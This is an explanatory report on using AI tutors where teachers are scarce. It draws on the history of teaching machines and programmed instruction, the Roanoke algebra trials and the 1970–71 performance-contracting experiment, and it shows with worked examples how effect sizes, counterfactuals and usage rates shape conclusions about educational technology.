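# What past teaching machines, televised lessons and MOOCs teach about using AI tutors where teachers are short

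## Teacher shortages, teaching technology and how its effects are measured

An AI tutor is software that teaches a pupil through conversation by explaining, asking questions and giving feedback. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some governments now hope that AI tutors can help where schools cannot find or afford enough teachers. Earlier governments had similar hopes for other technologies. From the 1950s, American schools tried programmed instruction, which divides material into small steps, each with a question and an immediate check of the answer. They also tried teaching machines, the devices that presented this material. From the 1960s, several countries broadcast lessons to classrooms by television and radio. In the 2010s, universities turned to massive open online courses (MOOCs), which have recorded lessons and automatically marked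 exercises and are open to very large numbers of students.

Thomas Edison said in 1922 that film would largely replace school textbooks within a few years. *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) includes this among many similar forecasts he made. Todd Oppenheimer's essay *The Computer Delusion* describes predictions for radio and teaching machines as well. William Levenson, head of the Cleveland schools' radio station, wrote in 1945 that portable radios might become as common in classrooms as blackboards. The psychologist B. F. Skinner recalled saying that pupils with teaching machines could learn twice as much in the same time.

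In *Futures That Never Happened*, Tyack and Hansot (1985) counted articles on classroom technology over fifty years and found that interest in radio, film, television and programmed instruction rose and fell in waves, each lasting about four to eight years. Most of the waves came when people worried about the cost of schooling, feared that teachers were incompetent or scarce, and felt some outside threat, such as the Depression or Sputnik. Article counts are much weaker evidence of what happened in classrooms than of what educators discussed. The machines were often missing from classrooms, and a 1961 study they cite found 1.65 television sets per school district after a decade of excitement about television. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about motives, because a scheme that its backers present as a cure for teacher vacancies may owe as much to a tight budget or a low opinion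 of teachers.

### What a teacher shortage is

The term "teacher shortage" covers three situations. A school may have a vacant post. It may have filled the post with someone who lacks training in teaching or in the subject. Or children who should be in school may have no place at one, so there is no post to fill. Statisticians count these situations differently, which makes countries' headline figures hard to compare.

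In October 2026, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, and three partner organisations projected that the world will need 50 million additional teachers by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026). Of these, 44 million are for primary and secondary schools and 6 million for pre-primary classes. The world now has about 107 million teachers, according to the Free Press Journal's *UNESCO Warns Of Global Teacher Crisis, Says 50 Million More Teachers Needed* (2026).

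The projected teacher shortage is a rough recruitment target, not a count of classrooms without a teacher. UNESCO's *Global report on teachers* (2023) explains the method behind an earlier projection, which also came to 44 million for primary and secondary schools. The statisticians assume that by 2030 every child will enrol in school and finish it, with no more than 40 pupils per teacher in primary schools and 25 in secondary schools. They calculate how many teachers this would take, allowing for population growth, and add replacements for those likely to leave in the meantime. Where a country has no data on leavers, they assume a rate of 5 per cent.

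Replacements made up 58 per cent of that target, but the share varied widely by region. Europe and Northern America needed 4.8 million recruits, about 4.5 million of them to replace teachers who leave. Sub-Saharan Africa needed 15 million, about 9.4 million of them for new posts, because the number of children there is growing fast. The share of sub-Saharan teachers with training also fell between 2000 and 2024, from 85 to 69 per cent in primary schools and from 79 to 59 per cent in secondary schools, according to UNESCO figures in *Teachers need training to lead education Transformation* (2025).

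Most of the known teacher shortage in the United States consists of posts held by teachers who are not fully certified for them. Tan, Baez and Patrick (2026), in *State Teacher Shortages 2026 Update*, counted 387,843 such teachers and 37,569 unfilled positions. The total, 425,412, is about one teaching post in eight. It is an undercount because only 29 states and the District of Columbia published vacancies. According to the Learning Policy Institute's *An Overview of Teacher Shortages* (2026), a school that cannot find a certified teacher can hire someone underprepared, use substitute teachers, enlarge classes, cancel courses or give its existing staff more work. This disproportionately affects pupils from poorer families and pupils of colour.

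A low vacancy count can mean that schools have the teachers they need or that they have stopped trying to hire them. The Department for Education's *School workforce in England* records 1,600 vacancies in November 2025, or 4 for every 1,000 teachers in service, down from a peak of 2,800 two years earlier. But Worth (2026) points out in *Headlines of more teachers masks a more mixed picture on teacher shortages* that the share of secondary teaching by non-specialists rose from 12.5 to 13.1 per cent over the latest year. Both can happen because a head teacher who cannot find a physicist can ask a biologist to take the physics class, which removes the vacancy from the statistics. Fewer newly trained teachers also started work in state schools that year, although more people had enrolled in training. Worth suspects that tight budgets and better retention left schools with fewer jobs to offer.

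### What schools want the technology to do

A substitute is a technology that replaces a teacher's lessons. Examples are a televised mathematics course in a village school without a mathematics teacher and an online chemistry course in a high school that has stopped advertising for a chemistry teacher. A supervising adult is usually still in the room during the lessons, but may have no training in the subject.

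A supplement adds something to a teacher's lessons, most often practice. For example, the teacher explains fractions, and the pupils then work through exercises on a screen, with corrections as they go. If the screen breaks, the pupils lose the practice but still have the lesson.

Support for a teacher who is present but weak in the subject falls between the two. City AM's *UK eyes AI in classrooms as schools face staffing strain* gives an example from Efekta, a company whose AI teaching platform is used in Brazil. Its chief executive, Stephen Hodges, said that 95 per cent of English teachers in São Paulo do not speak English, and that such a teacher becomes "a motivator and a coach" while the software supplies the English. The 95 per cent figure needs checking, since Hodges sells the product. The software nominally supports these teachers, but it substitutes for them in the English itself,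 because their pupils have no other source of it in the room.

Technology that substitutes for a teacher is appealing because one good lesson can reach any number of pupils. Skinner (1958), in *Teaching Machines*, argued that building schools and training teachers could not alone meet the demand for education, and that any other field would have turned to labour-saving equipment long before. He also pointed out that film and television present material, sometimes very well, but contribute little or nothing to the exchange between teacher and pupil, and run on whether or not the pupil has understood. His own machines allowed only a narrow exchange, in which the pupil answered a question fixed in advance and saw the right answer.

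An AI tutor allows a much wider exchange with the pupil than teaching machines or recorded lessons do. A pupil who writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 can get a reply about that particular mistake, adding the numerators and denominators separately. The pupil can object, ask for an example with pizzas, or switch to another language, and the tutor can adjust its reply. A recording can't do this, however good the teacher. But a language model can also make mistakes that a carefully edited recording would not, such as giving a wrong explanation in fluent prose or handing the answer to a pupil who only wants to finish. Using an AI tutor also doesn't settle who will notice when a child stops working or doesn't come to school.

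### Standard deviations

Researchers usually state learning gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. Scores on many tests form roughly a bell curve, and about two thirds of pupils then lie within one SD of the average. Take a test with an average of 60 points and an SD of 12. About two thirds of pupils score between 48 and 72. Suppose that pupils with a new tool average 63, while similar pupils without it average 60. The gain is

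(63 − 60) / 12 = 0.25 SD.

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.25 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 60th. In a ranking of a hundred pupils without the tool, that pupil would overtake about ten. The same gain would move a pupil at the 10th percentile only to about the 15th, and one at the 90th to about the 94th, because fewer pupils have scores close to theirs.

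An effect expressed in SDs can mislead because it depends on how much pupils' scores vary. In a selective school, where pupils are more alike, the SD on the same test might be 6, and the same three points would count as 0.5 SD. The choice of test matters at least as much. Pupils who have practised on a supplier's exercises tend to do well on a test made of similar exercises, whether or not they can use the mathematics elsewhere. Safer evidence comes from an independent test that the supplier neither wrote nor had access to, and that pupils take without the tool's help.

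Percentage gains are even harder to interpret. City AM reports that Efekta links its platform to gains of roughly 25 to 30 per cent in pupils' marks in some of the places that use it. A rise in the average mark from 40 to 50 is a 25 per cent gain, but it is one SD if the SD is 10 and half an SD if the SD is 20. Pupils' marks also tend to rise over a school year anyway, because pupils are being taught. The article gives no comparison group, and without one nobody can tell how much of the rise the software caused.

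### The counterfactual

The counterfactual is what the same pupils would have had without the technology, which might be a qualified teacher, an untrained one, or no school. The technology's estimated effect depends heavily on this counterfactual, as an invented example shows. Three towns adopt the same AI mathematics course for pupils of the same ability. Pupils in all three towns average 50 points on a test at the end of the year, with a standard deviation of 20.

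| What the pupils would otherwise have had | Average without the course | Average with the course | Effect of the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| A qualified mathematics teacher | 56 | 50 | −0.3 SD |
| An adult without mathematics training | 48 | 50 | +0.1 SD |
| No mathematics lessons | 42 | 50 | +0.4 SD |

The course is the same in every row. A supplier with results from the last town and a teachers' union with results from the first could both quote their figures honestly, yet they would disagree about whether the course works.

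The kind of shortage therefore affects what a machine should be compared with. On the American count, the usual alternative is a teacher without full certification, so a comparison with an empty classroom would overstate the machine's benefit, especially if that teacher is very good, as some no doubt are. In a district with no secondary school, an empty classroom may be the right comparison. Where a post is empty because the budget is small, the comparison should also include the teaching time that the software money might have paid for.

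Researchers cannot teach the same children both with and without a tool, so they need a second group for comparison. Schools that volunteer for a new technology are poorly matched with schools that do not, because they may have keener head teachers or more money. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the technology by lot, so that the groups differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. Researchers often randomise whole schools rather than individual pupils, because pupils in one class share a teacher and may share the tool. The number of schools then matters more than the number of pupils, so a trial with two thousand children in four schools is still small.

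Assigning classes by lottery makes a comparison fair, but the result applies only to the arrangements compared. If every class in a trial keeps its trained teacher and half of the classes also get an AI tutor, the trial measures the effect of adding the tutor. The result would not justify a ministry's decision to do without the teacher, because the trial did not test that. Interpreting the AI tutor trials of 2024 to 2026 requires the same care.

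### Pupils offered a tool and pupils who use it

Many pupils who receive a learning tool hardly touch it. Suppose that a school system offers an AI tutor to 1,000 pupils as a supplement, and that 200 of them reach regular use, meaning that they use it as often as its makers recommend. Those 200 gain 0.30 SD and the other 800 gain nothing. The average effect on everyone offered the tool is

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 SD.

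Both numbers are correct. The effect on users, 0.30 SD, shows what the tool can do for the kind of pupil who is willing to use it. The effect on all pupils offered the tool, 0.06 SD, shows what the school system got for its money. A minister needs the second figure, because buying licences does not ensure that pupils will use the tool diligently.

Suppliers sometimes compare users with non-users directly, which produces the worst exaggerations. Pupils who practise voluntarily would often have done well anyway. If the 200 regular users would have scored 0.40 SD above their classmates without any tutor, the direct comparison gives a gap of 0.70 SD, more than twice the true effect of 0.30 SD. A randomised trial allows a better estimate. Researchers compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who was not, which gives a difference of 0.06 SD, then divide by the share of the first group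 who used it, which gives 0.30 SD. This estimate is sound only if the offer made no difference to the pupils who ignored it and nobody in the comparison group obtained the tool.

With a substitute the first of those conditions fails. A pupil who ignores a supplement still has the teacher's lesson, while a pupil who ignores a substitute has very little. Let the 800 in the example lose 0.10 SD each because the software has replaced their lessons. The average effect becomes

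0.20 × 0.30 − 0.80 × 0.10 = −0.02 SD,

a slight loss overall, from a tool that helps its users as much as before. Low use is a waste of money when the tool is an extra, and does real damage when the tool is the lesson.

Usage records can also be unreliable. City AM reports that Efekta had to set up a kind of "anti-cheating" team after pupils used AI tools to get round their assignments. A log of completed exercises would have counted those pupils as regular users.

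## Programmed instruction in American schools, 1954 to 1970

Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, designed machines in the 1920s that gave and marked multiple-choice tests. A student read a question and pressed a button to answer. After a right answer the machine moved on to the next question, and after a wrong one it counted the error and let the student try again. Pressey saw that such a machine could teach as well as test, because students found out at once whether they were right. He also saw that each student could work at a different speed. He hoped for an "industrial revolution in education" and tried to sell the devices, but had little success and gave up the work in 1932.

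In the autumn of 1953, Skinner visited his daughter's arithmetic class at a private school in Massachusetts, according to *The Engineered Student*, an excerpt from Watters's history of teaching machines. Some children finished early and squirmed, others could not finish, and everyone had to wait until the next day to learn which answers were right. Skinner had trained pigeons by rewarding each correct movement with food, which he called reinforcement. He believed that children also learned best when reinforcement, such as the news that an answer was right, followed immediately. In a talk in Pittsburgh in March 1954, he guessed that a child needed about 25,000 reinforcements to learn school arithmetic. No teacher with a full class could supply so many, and he concluded that "as a mere reinforcing mechanism, the teacher is out of date".

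Pressey encouraged Skinner at first, but later sent him a warning. Students had learned very quickly on Pressey's own machines, but when he repeated some of the material a week later in a slightly different context, they remembered very little. When he also reworded the questions, they remembered almost nothing. The machines had produced lasting learning only as part of a wider course. Pressey urged Skinner to keep experimenting before anyone manufactured the new device. Skinner thought his own theory and machine were better than Pressey's and went ahead.

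### The shortage as an argument for machines

The baby boom was filling American schools when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. *Can Machines Replace Teachers?* (2022), The Saturday Evening Post's look back at its own 1960 report, says desperate educators considered a longer school year and "educated housewives as aides". After the launch, a federal law of 1958 set aside 70 million dollars a year for equipment to teach science, mathematics and foreign languages, according to *The Technocratic Momentum after 1945, the Development of Teaching Machines* (Tröhler, 2013).

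Mathematics teachers were scarce. Maltby (1964), in *The Mathematics Teacher Shortage, Class Size and Programmed Learning*, a master's thesis by a mathematics teacher, reports that about 8,100 new mathematics teachers entered American schools in 1963, when schools needed at least 11,200 to keep the shortage from getting worse. A year earlier, more graduates were ready to teach physical education than mathematics. Schools had physical education posts for only a third of the graduates ready to teach it, and Maltby presumed that many of the rest ended up teaching mathematics.

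Promoters presented teaching machines as a way for schools to do more with the teachers they had. Time magazine suggested that machines might ease the shortage by helping teachers to teach. A 1960 *Fortune* article speculated that a teacher with a programmed course might supervise three or four times as many pupils, according to Watters's *Teaching Machines* (2021). Colleges had a similar problem. Dartmouth College had about 140 first-year students of German in 1960, too many for professors to practise basic sentences with each of them, so the German department bought eleven machines, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *a search for a faster and better way to learn* (1961). The professors continued to teach, and the machines supplemented their lessons.

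Skinner denied that machines would replace teachers. In his 1958 article he called the machines "capital equipment to be used by teachers to save time and labor". They would take over drill and marking, leaving teachers the work that needed a human being. Skinner expected each teacher to have more pupils but work fewer hours with fewer chores, and he thought teachers could then ask for better pay. His position was more careful than the headlines suggested, but it still assumed fewer teachers per pupil, and a superintendent with an empty mathematics post could easily take it as permission to leave the post empty.

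### How a program worked

A program was a long series of short items called frames. Each frame gave a little information and left a gap for the pupil to fill. Skinner's article includes part of a high-school physics program on light. Five of its frames, shortened and reworded, run like this:

| What the pupil reads | Answer | What the frame does |
|---|---|---|
| The fine wire in a bulb is a filament. The bulb lights when an ___ current heats the filament. | electric | Introduces "filament" |
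| A weak battery gives little current, so the fine wire, or ___, stays fairly cool. | filament | Asks for the new word, with "fine wire" as a hint |
| A cooler filament gives off ___ light. | less | Links heat and light |
| To emit light is to send it out. The light a filament emits depends on how ___ it is. | hot | Introduces "emit" |
| When the battery is weak, the ___ may glow only a dull red. | filament | Asks for the word again, without the hint |

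The pupil sees one frame at a time through a window in the machine and writes the missing word on a strip of paper. Lifting a lever slides the written word under a transparent cover, where the pupil can no longer change it, and uncovers the right answer. If the two match, the pupil pushes the lever sideways, which punches a hole beside the answer and keeps that frame from appearing again. The next frame then appears, whether or not the answer was right. On the second pass the pupil sees only the missed frames, and the lesson ends when none are left.

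These programs were called linear because all pupils took the same frames in the same order, differing only in speed. Skinner wanted pupils to write their answers because he cared about recall, and because multiple-choice questions have to include believable wrong answers, which pupils might remember. He aimed for an error rate of only about 5 per cent, according to Time. To achieve this, program writers had to remove ambiguities that a textbook author might never notice. In one frame of the physics lesson, pupils had to complete a statement that a glowing wire gives off "heat and" something else. Without the words "heat and", a pupil could correctly answer "heat" and miss the point about light.

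Writers also used pupils' mistakes to decide which frames to change. Susan Meyer Markle, who worked in Skinner's group at Harvard and set out many of the rules for writing frames, called the result "an applied science of textbook writing", according to Edutopia's *The Early History of Edtech*. This was an advance on textbooks and films, whose makers seldom learned which sentence had confused the class. It was also laborious. Skinner estimated that four school years of spelling alone might take 25,000 frames, and writers had to draft them, test them on pupils and rewrite the ones that failed.

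Unlike Skinner, the psychologist Norman Crowder, who had taught Air Force technicians to find faults in bombsights, expected pupils to make mistakes and wanted to use them. His programs gave a longer passage and then a multiple-choice question. A right answer led to new material, and a wrong one to an explanation of that error, perhaps with a mild scolding, and another try. Crowder put these branching programs into machines and "scrambled books", which sent readers back and forth between pages.

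A pupil might add 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5. A branching program could offer 2/5 as one of the choices and send anyone who picked it to a page on common denominators. But the author had to foresee the mistake, because a pupil who got some other wrong answer would find no page for it. A linear program was meant to prevent the error by leading up to the sum in steps too small to get wrong.

The choice between linear and branching programs made less difference to learning than their inventors expected. In one experiment that Maltby describes, about ninety students took a 93-item course in statistics. Those with a linear program and those with a program that branched forward learned the same amount in the same time, while those with a version that sent them backward took longer and learned less. In another experiment, 77 eighth-grade boys worked through the same mathematics program on a machine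 or in one of two book layouts. All three groups did equally well, but the boys with machines took much longer. Both experiments were very short, so they could easily have missed a difference. Still, the second gave schools with tight budgets a reason to doubt that the machines were worth buying.

### The Roanoke algebra experiment

The most celebrated trial of programmed instruction began in February 1960 in Roanoke, Virginia. Allen Calvin, a psychologist at nearby Hollins College, had a $68,000 grant from the Carnegie Foundation, and the superintendent of schools, Edward Rushton, had an overcrowded district. They gave ninth-grade algebra to 34 eighth-grade pupils at one junior high school. The school had already picked its strongest third in mathematics for ordinary algebra classes, and Calvin and Rushton chose the 34 from the rest. If the experiment failed, these pupils could take algebra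 the following year as usual.

The pupils worked on machines for 50 minutes a day and had no homework. A trained teacher was in the room but only supervised, giving no explanations or help. The pupils finished the year's course in about one semester. Time reported that 41 per cent of them (14 pupils) tested at ninth-grade level or better. Researchers retested 25 of the 34 pupils the next year, and those pupils averaged at least 90 per cent of their first scores.

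This was a good result for pupils who were outside the top third and a year younger than usual, but the publicity exaggerated it. Maltby, whose source put the share at 43 per cent, explains that these were the pupils who beat the average ninth-grader's score on a national test. More than half therefore did not, although Rushton wrote that the pupils had scored at least average. Without the program, the pupils would have had no algebra that year, so the pilot showed that they could learn a good deal of it from a machine. Because there was no comparison group, it could not show that they learned faster or better than they would have with a teacher. They also knew they were pioneers and were so excited that they hurried through lunch to get to their machines. Rushton and the researchers admitted that the attention may have raised the scores.

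In the second year, the researchers compared three kinds of class. About 900 pupils in three high schools took part, in 32 classes with 11 teachers, and the district assigned them at random to one of the three kinds. The first had ordinary lessons and homework. The other two used programmed textbooks and had no homework. In one of these, the teacher could help in any way, while in the other the teacher could discuss test results but give no other help.

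The results varied by course. In first-year algebra, pupils who used a program without help scored significantly higher than those in ordinary lessons, and about the same as those who had both a program and a teacher's help. In second-year algebra, the ordinary classes did better, and in geometry no method did better than the others. Watters notes that Rushton wrote little about these last two courses. Nearly three quarters of the first-year algebra pupils who used programs finished early, a few of them by December, while others needed more than a year.

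The first-year algebra result is the best evidence from Roanoke that a program could replace a teacher's lessons, and it came from ordinary schools over a full course. But it rests on only 11 teachers, and one of them was hostile to the project and failed 30 per cent of her pupils, which could have moved the averages noticeably. The programmed textbooks arrived at the last minute, so teachers had no chance to prepare. The people reporting the results also had a stake in them. Encyclopaedia Britannica Films, which published the programs, had been deeply involved since May 1960. It later published both of Rushton's books about the experiment, and Calvin and much of his team moved to an office the company opened in California.

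The pupils' preferences are harder to attribute to salesmanship. When asked after the pilot how they would like to learn, 24 of the 34 pupils chose the program with a teacher's help, 8 chose the program alone, and 2 chose ordinary lessons.

### What later reviews found

In *The Research on Programed Instruction* (1964), Wilbur Schramm counted 36 comparisons of programmed instruction with ordinary teaching. Pupils using programs did significantly better in 17, pupils in ordinary classes did significantly better in one, and the other 18 showed no significant difference. Jamison, Suppes and Wells concluded in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Instructional Media* (1974) that programmed instruction was generally about as effective as ordinary teaching and might save pupils some time.

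James Kulik and his colleagues later averaged the sizes of the effects, which is more informative than counting the studies that favored programmed instruction. In *Programmed Instruction in Secondary Education* (1982), Kulik, Schwalb and Kulik pooled 48 studies and found an average gain of 0.08 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. For colleges, Kulik, Cohen and Ebeling (1980) found a gain of about 0.24 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, perhaps because older students were better at working alone.

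Pressey thought the favourable comparisons overstated the benefits of programmed instruction. In 1964 he took 54 frames from a psychology program that Skinner had written with James Holland, filled in the blanks, and cut the resulting text, which was repetitive, from about 1,100 words to 360 words of plain English. According to Maltby, students of education who read the short version learned as much as those who worked through the frames, in a fifteenth of the time. Pressey's experiment was as brief as the ones he criticised, and results from adults reading psychology may not apply to children learning algebra. But it weakens the claims about speed, because a program that is faster than a slow lesson may still be slower than a clear page of text.

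An average effect near zero does not show that a program can work without a teacher. In the longest study Maltby found apart from Roanoke, 195 fourth-graders in Norfolk, Virginia, studied mathematics for a year, and those who used programs scored higher than those who did not. But their teachers stayed in the room and taught alongside the program, and classes were no larger than before, so the schools saved no teaching time. Maltby, who had only the pilot's figures from Roanoke, concluded that using programs to end the shortage of mathematics teachers had "no experimental backing". Roanoke's second-year results give the idea slight support, in one of three courses.

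### Why schools dropped the machines

Schools dropped the machines before they dropped the programs. Roanoke replaced its machines with programmed textbooks after the pilot because a machine cost 70 dollars and a textbook only 12. Other machines cost from 20 dollars, for a plastic box through which pupils pushed paper with a pencil eraser, to 1,250 dollars, for Crowder's microfilm device. Every revision of a program also required new tapes or film. Maurice Sullivan, who wrote programs at Hollins College, complained that teaching machines "only enriched the people who made machines".

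Companies were selling teaching machines before there were many programs to run on them. A tested program for a full-year course cost as much as 75,000 dollars to produce, and Time reported that such programs were still scarce. By Skinner's account, the former high-school teacher who wrote the Roanoke algebra program could barely stay ahead of the 34 pupils using it. Careful testing and rewriting were supposed to set programs apart from textbooks, but they were also the most tempting steps for a publisher in a hurry to skip because they were expensive.

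Boredom was partly a consequence of the method. Steps small enough to prevent nearly every error are often too small to be interesting, and Sullivan came to think the standard linear program was too repetitive, especially for struggling readers. He rewrote his own programs so that each frame followed more naturally from the one before. The pupils who rushed to the machines in the spring of 1960 were working on something new and famous, but that appeal might not last for a child on frame 9,000 of a spelling course.

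Schools also had to decide what to do with pupils who finished early. In Skinner's scheme, a grade would show how far a pupil had got, so a C might mean halfway through the course, and everyone could earn an A in time. But American schools moved children up a year at a time. At Roanoke, some of those who finished early went on to more advanced mathematics, while others used the hours to study for other subjects. Finishing algebra half a year early is worth much less if the next course doesn't start until September, and a pupil who needs fourteen months is in serious difficulty because the next course starts before they have finished.

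Skinner never accepted that the method had failed. In *The Shame of American Education* (1984), he was still promising, after thirty years, that schools could teach twice as much in the same time if they used what psychologists had learned. Tröhler quotes a 1954 film in which Skinner called this "a conservative estimate", but in 1958 Skinner wrote that nobody had yet attempted a large-scale evaluation of machine teaching, and the reviews did not support his estimate. He had better grounds for complaining about how schools used programs, because few schools reorganised the school year and many bought material that hardly anyone had tested. Yet Roanoke had full-length courses and an enthusiastic superintendent, and let pupils go at their own pace, and the programs did better there in only one of the three courses.

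Watters reads the same history as a fantasy of automated schooling that the press and the companies sustained regardless of what happened in classrooms. She also objects to the method's aims. "There was very, very little freedom in Skinner's vision," she told EdSurge for *The Long and Surprising History of ‘Teaching Machines’* (2021). Michael Horn, reviewing her book in *The Quest for an “Automatic Teacher”*, found the story compelling and the commentary flawed. Her scepticism about Roanoke is well placed, because she shows how closely the researchers and the publisher worked together. Her objection about freedom is fair, since the pupil never asks a question in such a system, but it doesn't settle whether pupils learned algebra. Most of the Roanoke pupils wanted to keep the program as long as they also had a teacher.

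### The attempt to make publishers show their evidence

In 1961, a joint committee of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the audiovisual department of the National Education Association issued its first guidance on judging programs. Schools could check a program's topics and spelling by reading it, but not whether pupils learned from it. The committee therefore advised schools to ask which pupils had tried the program, under what conditions, and what they had learned. Its fuller recommendations of 1966 asked publishers to put this evidence in a technical report and to base their claims on it.

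The committee could only advise, and early on it seems to have had little effect. When Maltby looked for evidence on Roanoke in 1964, four years after the pilot, he could find no proper report of the whole project. Encyclopaedia Britannica Films sent him case histories, which he thought much less solid than they looked, and in all but one of them a teacher had helped the pupils. He also heard gossip that Virginia schools had locked their machines in a cupboard after a year. By 1966 the excitement was fading, and a publisher that ignored the recommendations risked losing only the business of schools that insisted on evidence. Few schools had staff who could read a technical report, even if one existed. In 1969 the school district of Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, tried to avoid this problem by paying a private firm according to the pupils' test results.

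## Teaching by contract in Texarkana and the federal experiment of 1970 to 1971

Texarkana turned to a private firm mainly because its poorer pupils were doing badly, and much less because it lacked teachers. *A Study of the Effects of Performance Contracting in Michigan* (Martz, 1974) describes a town with 6 per cent unemployment, more and more pupils dropping out, and a wide gap between the achievement of black and white pupils. School officials feared that integration would lead to severe academic difficulties unless they addressed the gap. The Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the federal agency that ran the War on Poverty, had a similar motive when it tried the idea in 18 school districts a year later.

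In both schemes, private firms took over reading and mathematics lessons from the schools, often using programmed materials. The firms still employed teachers, so neither scheme tested machines alone. But in 1973 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published an unusually detailed audit of the federal scheme's contracted teaching, *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*.

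### The Texarkana contract

*Performance Contracting in Education* (Hall and Stucker, 1971) defines a performance contract as an agreement in which a firm teaches a selected group of pupils and is paid according to their measured achievement. Such contracts appealed to districts that could not judge a publisher's evidence, because a firm with a bad program would lose its own money.

England had already tried a similar system, called payment by results, in its elementary schools from 1863 to 1897. According to Martz, it ended after teachers had learned to beat the examinations. The main advocates of the American version in Washington were Leon Lessinger, a senior official at the Office of Education, and his colleague Charles Blaschke.

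In the autumn of 1969 Texarkana gave its contract to Dorsett Educational Systems, an Oklahoma company that made teaching machines. Pupils at risk of dropping out worked through programmed lessons at Dorsett's learning centres. The federal government paid most of the bill. Dorsett's pay depended on how far it raised pupils' achievement above a guaranteed minimum of one grade level. Grade levels are scores on a national scale, where 5.0 is the average for a child starting fifth grade and 1.0 is the average gain in a year.

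The first reported results, early in 1970, were excellent. Then it emerged that Dorsett had been "teaching to the tests", in GAO's words, and the gains became impossible to interpret. Programmed lessons are especially open to this because a frame is already a short question with a short answer, so a test question fits into one with hardly any rewriting. Even a few such questions can distort the results. If the average sixth-grader gets 24 questions right on a reading test and the average seventh-grader gets 28, a pupil who has met four of the questions in lessons can seem to have gained a year.

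Edward Trice, the Texarkana superintendent, defended the scheme by citing its dropout rate. According to Martz, he said that only 8 of 800 potential dropouts had left school in the first two years, compared with about 200 at the usual rate for such pupils. Leaked test answers could not have affected this figure, but Trice had no comparison group, and the figure depends on who counted as a potential dropout.

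### The federal experiment

Favorable reports from Texarkana had already persuaded the OEO to try performance contracts on a large scale. Hall and Stucker counted nearly 100 districts that had used such contracts for reading and mathematics by 1971, and Time mentioned a poll in which two thirds of school-board members were interested in trying them.

The experiment ran for the school year 1970–71, cost about $6 million and covered about 27,000 pupils in grades 1 to 3 and 7 to 9. Six firms, each working in three districts, were to teach roughly 10,000 of these pupils in total. The rest served as comparison groups. The most important of these, the control group, attended other schools in the same districts and had ordinary lessons. The OEO hired Education Turnkey Systems to help design and monitor the experiment. Its president, Blaschke, knew the subject as well as anyone but had also been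 promoting teaching by contract.

Three quarters of a firm's possible pay depended on national tests at the start and end of the year. One firm guaranteed that its older pupils would gain 1.5 grade levels. It earned $82.50 for each pupil who did so in a subject, plus $15 for every further 0.1. A pupil who gained 2.0 in reading was therefore worth

$82.50 + 5 × $15 = $157.50,

while a pupil who gained 1.4 was worth nothing.

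A scale like this pays firms for lucky test scores. Suppose two pupils have both really gained 1.3 grade levels, but one scores 0.3 too high and the other 0.3 too low, so their recorded gains are 1.6 and 1.0. The firm earns $97.50 for the first and loses nothing on the second, although neither pupil's real gain reached the guarantee. The scale also gives a firm good reason to concentrate on pupils just short of the guarantee.

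Because test questions had leaked in Texarkana, the OEO used one test to evaluate the experiment and others to decide the firms' pay. In each grade above the first, it randomly assigned each pupil to one of three payment tests, so that a firm could not know which one a given pupil would take. The testing company blanked out the publishers' names. Education Turnkey Systems checked the firms' lessons for material too close to the tests.

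Early in 1972 the OEO announced that the firms had not done significantly better than ordinary schools. It called the result "another failure in our search" for ways to help poor children learn. These were the average scores, in grade levels, with the firms' pupils first and the control group second:

| Grade | Reading at the start | Gain in reading | Mathematics at the start | Gain in mathematics |
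|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 / 2.3 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 2.2 / 2.3 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| 7 | 4.5 / 5.0 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 4.7 / 5.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| 8 | 4.8 / 5.6 | 0.9 / 1.0 | 5.4 / 5.9 | 0.8 / 1.0 |
| 9 | 5.6 / 6.4 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 6.0 / 6.6 | 0.8 / 0.8 |

The table omits first-graders because their first test had no grade-level scale. On the raw scores, 4 of the 12 combinations of grade and subject showed statistically significant differences. The OEO dismissed these because none reached half a grade level, the smallest difference it considered educationally important. That was a very high threshold for pupils who were gaining well under a grade level a year. A lower one would not have changed much, though, since the largest difference in the table is 0.2 of a grade level, and it favours the ordinary schools.

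### What the auditors found

GAO concluded that the experiment had not settled whether performance contracts worked. Its most serious objection was to how pupils were chosen. The OEO had meant to assign schools at random, but instead gave the firms the weakest schools in each district and then looked for similar schools to serve as controls, which turned out to be poorly matched. In 212 comparisons of starting scores across districts, grades and subjects, the control pupils were ahead in 119 and behind in 18. In at least seven districts the groups also differed in racial composition. Pupils who start further behind usually progress more slowly, so the comparison was biased against the firms.

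Nobody monitored the control schools. One of them had a special programme for its weakest pupils, and nothing prevented control teachers from teaching to the test, which the OEO was checking the firms for. Saretsky (1975), in *The John Henry Effect*, suggested that teachers who see an innovation as a threat to their jobs may also work unusually hard while the experiment lasts. He named the effect after the railway worker in the folk song who raced a steam drill. He had first made the argument about this experiment in 1972, when he pointed out that mathematics scores in the control schools were well above those of the two previous years. A better cohort of pupils or some other reform could explain the same rise, as a World Bank blog post on the effect notes. Saretsky also had interviews in which project directors described control teachers as out to prove themselves. His explanation is plausible,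 but the evidence for it is thin, and monitoring the control schools might have tested it.

Lesson time also differed. In nine of the ten districts with usable records, the youngest control pupils spent longer on reading each day than the firms' pupils did. In one district, the control pupils had two hours and the firm's pupils had 45 minutes. This too would tend to put the firms at a disadvantage, although GAO cites research suggesting that small children do worse in long lessons. Some firms may have got similar results in less time, which would have been useful to a district short of teachers.

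The OEO had chosen six firms because each offered a different method, but the firms kept changing their methods during the year. The district staff who ran the projects reported that almost all the firms ended up with similar core materials, and no firm used exactly the same materials in all three of its districts. Even a clear success would have been hard to copy, because nobody could have identified what had caused it.

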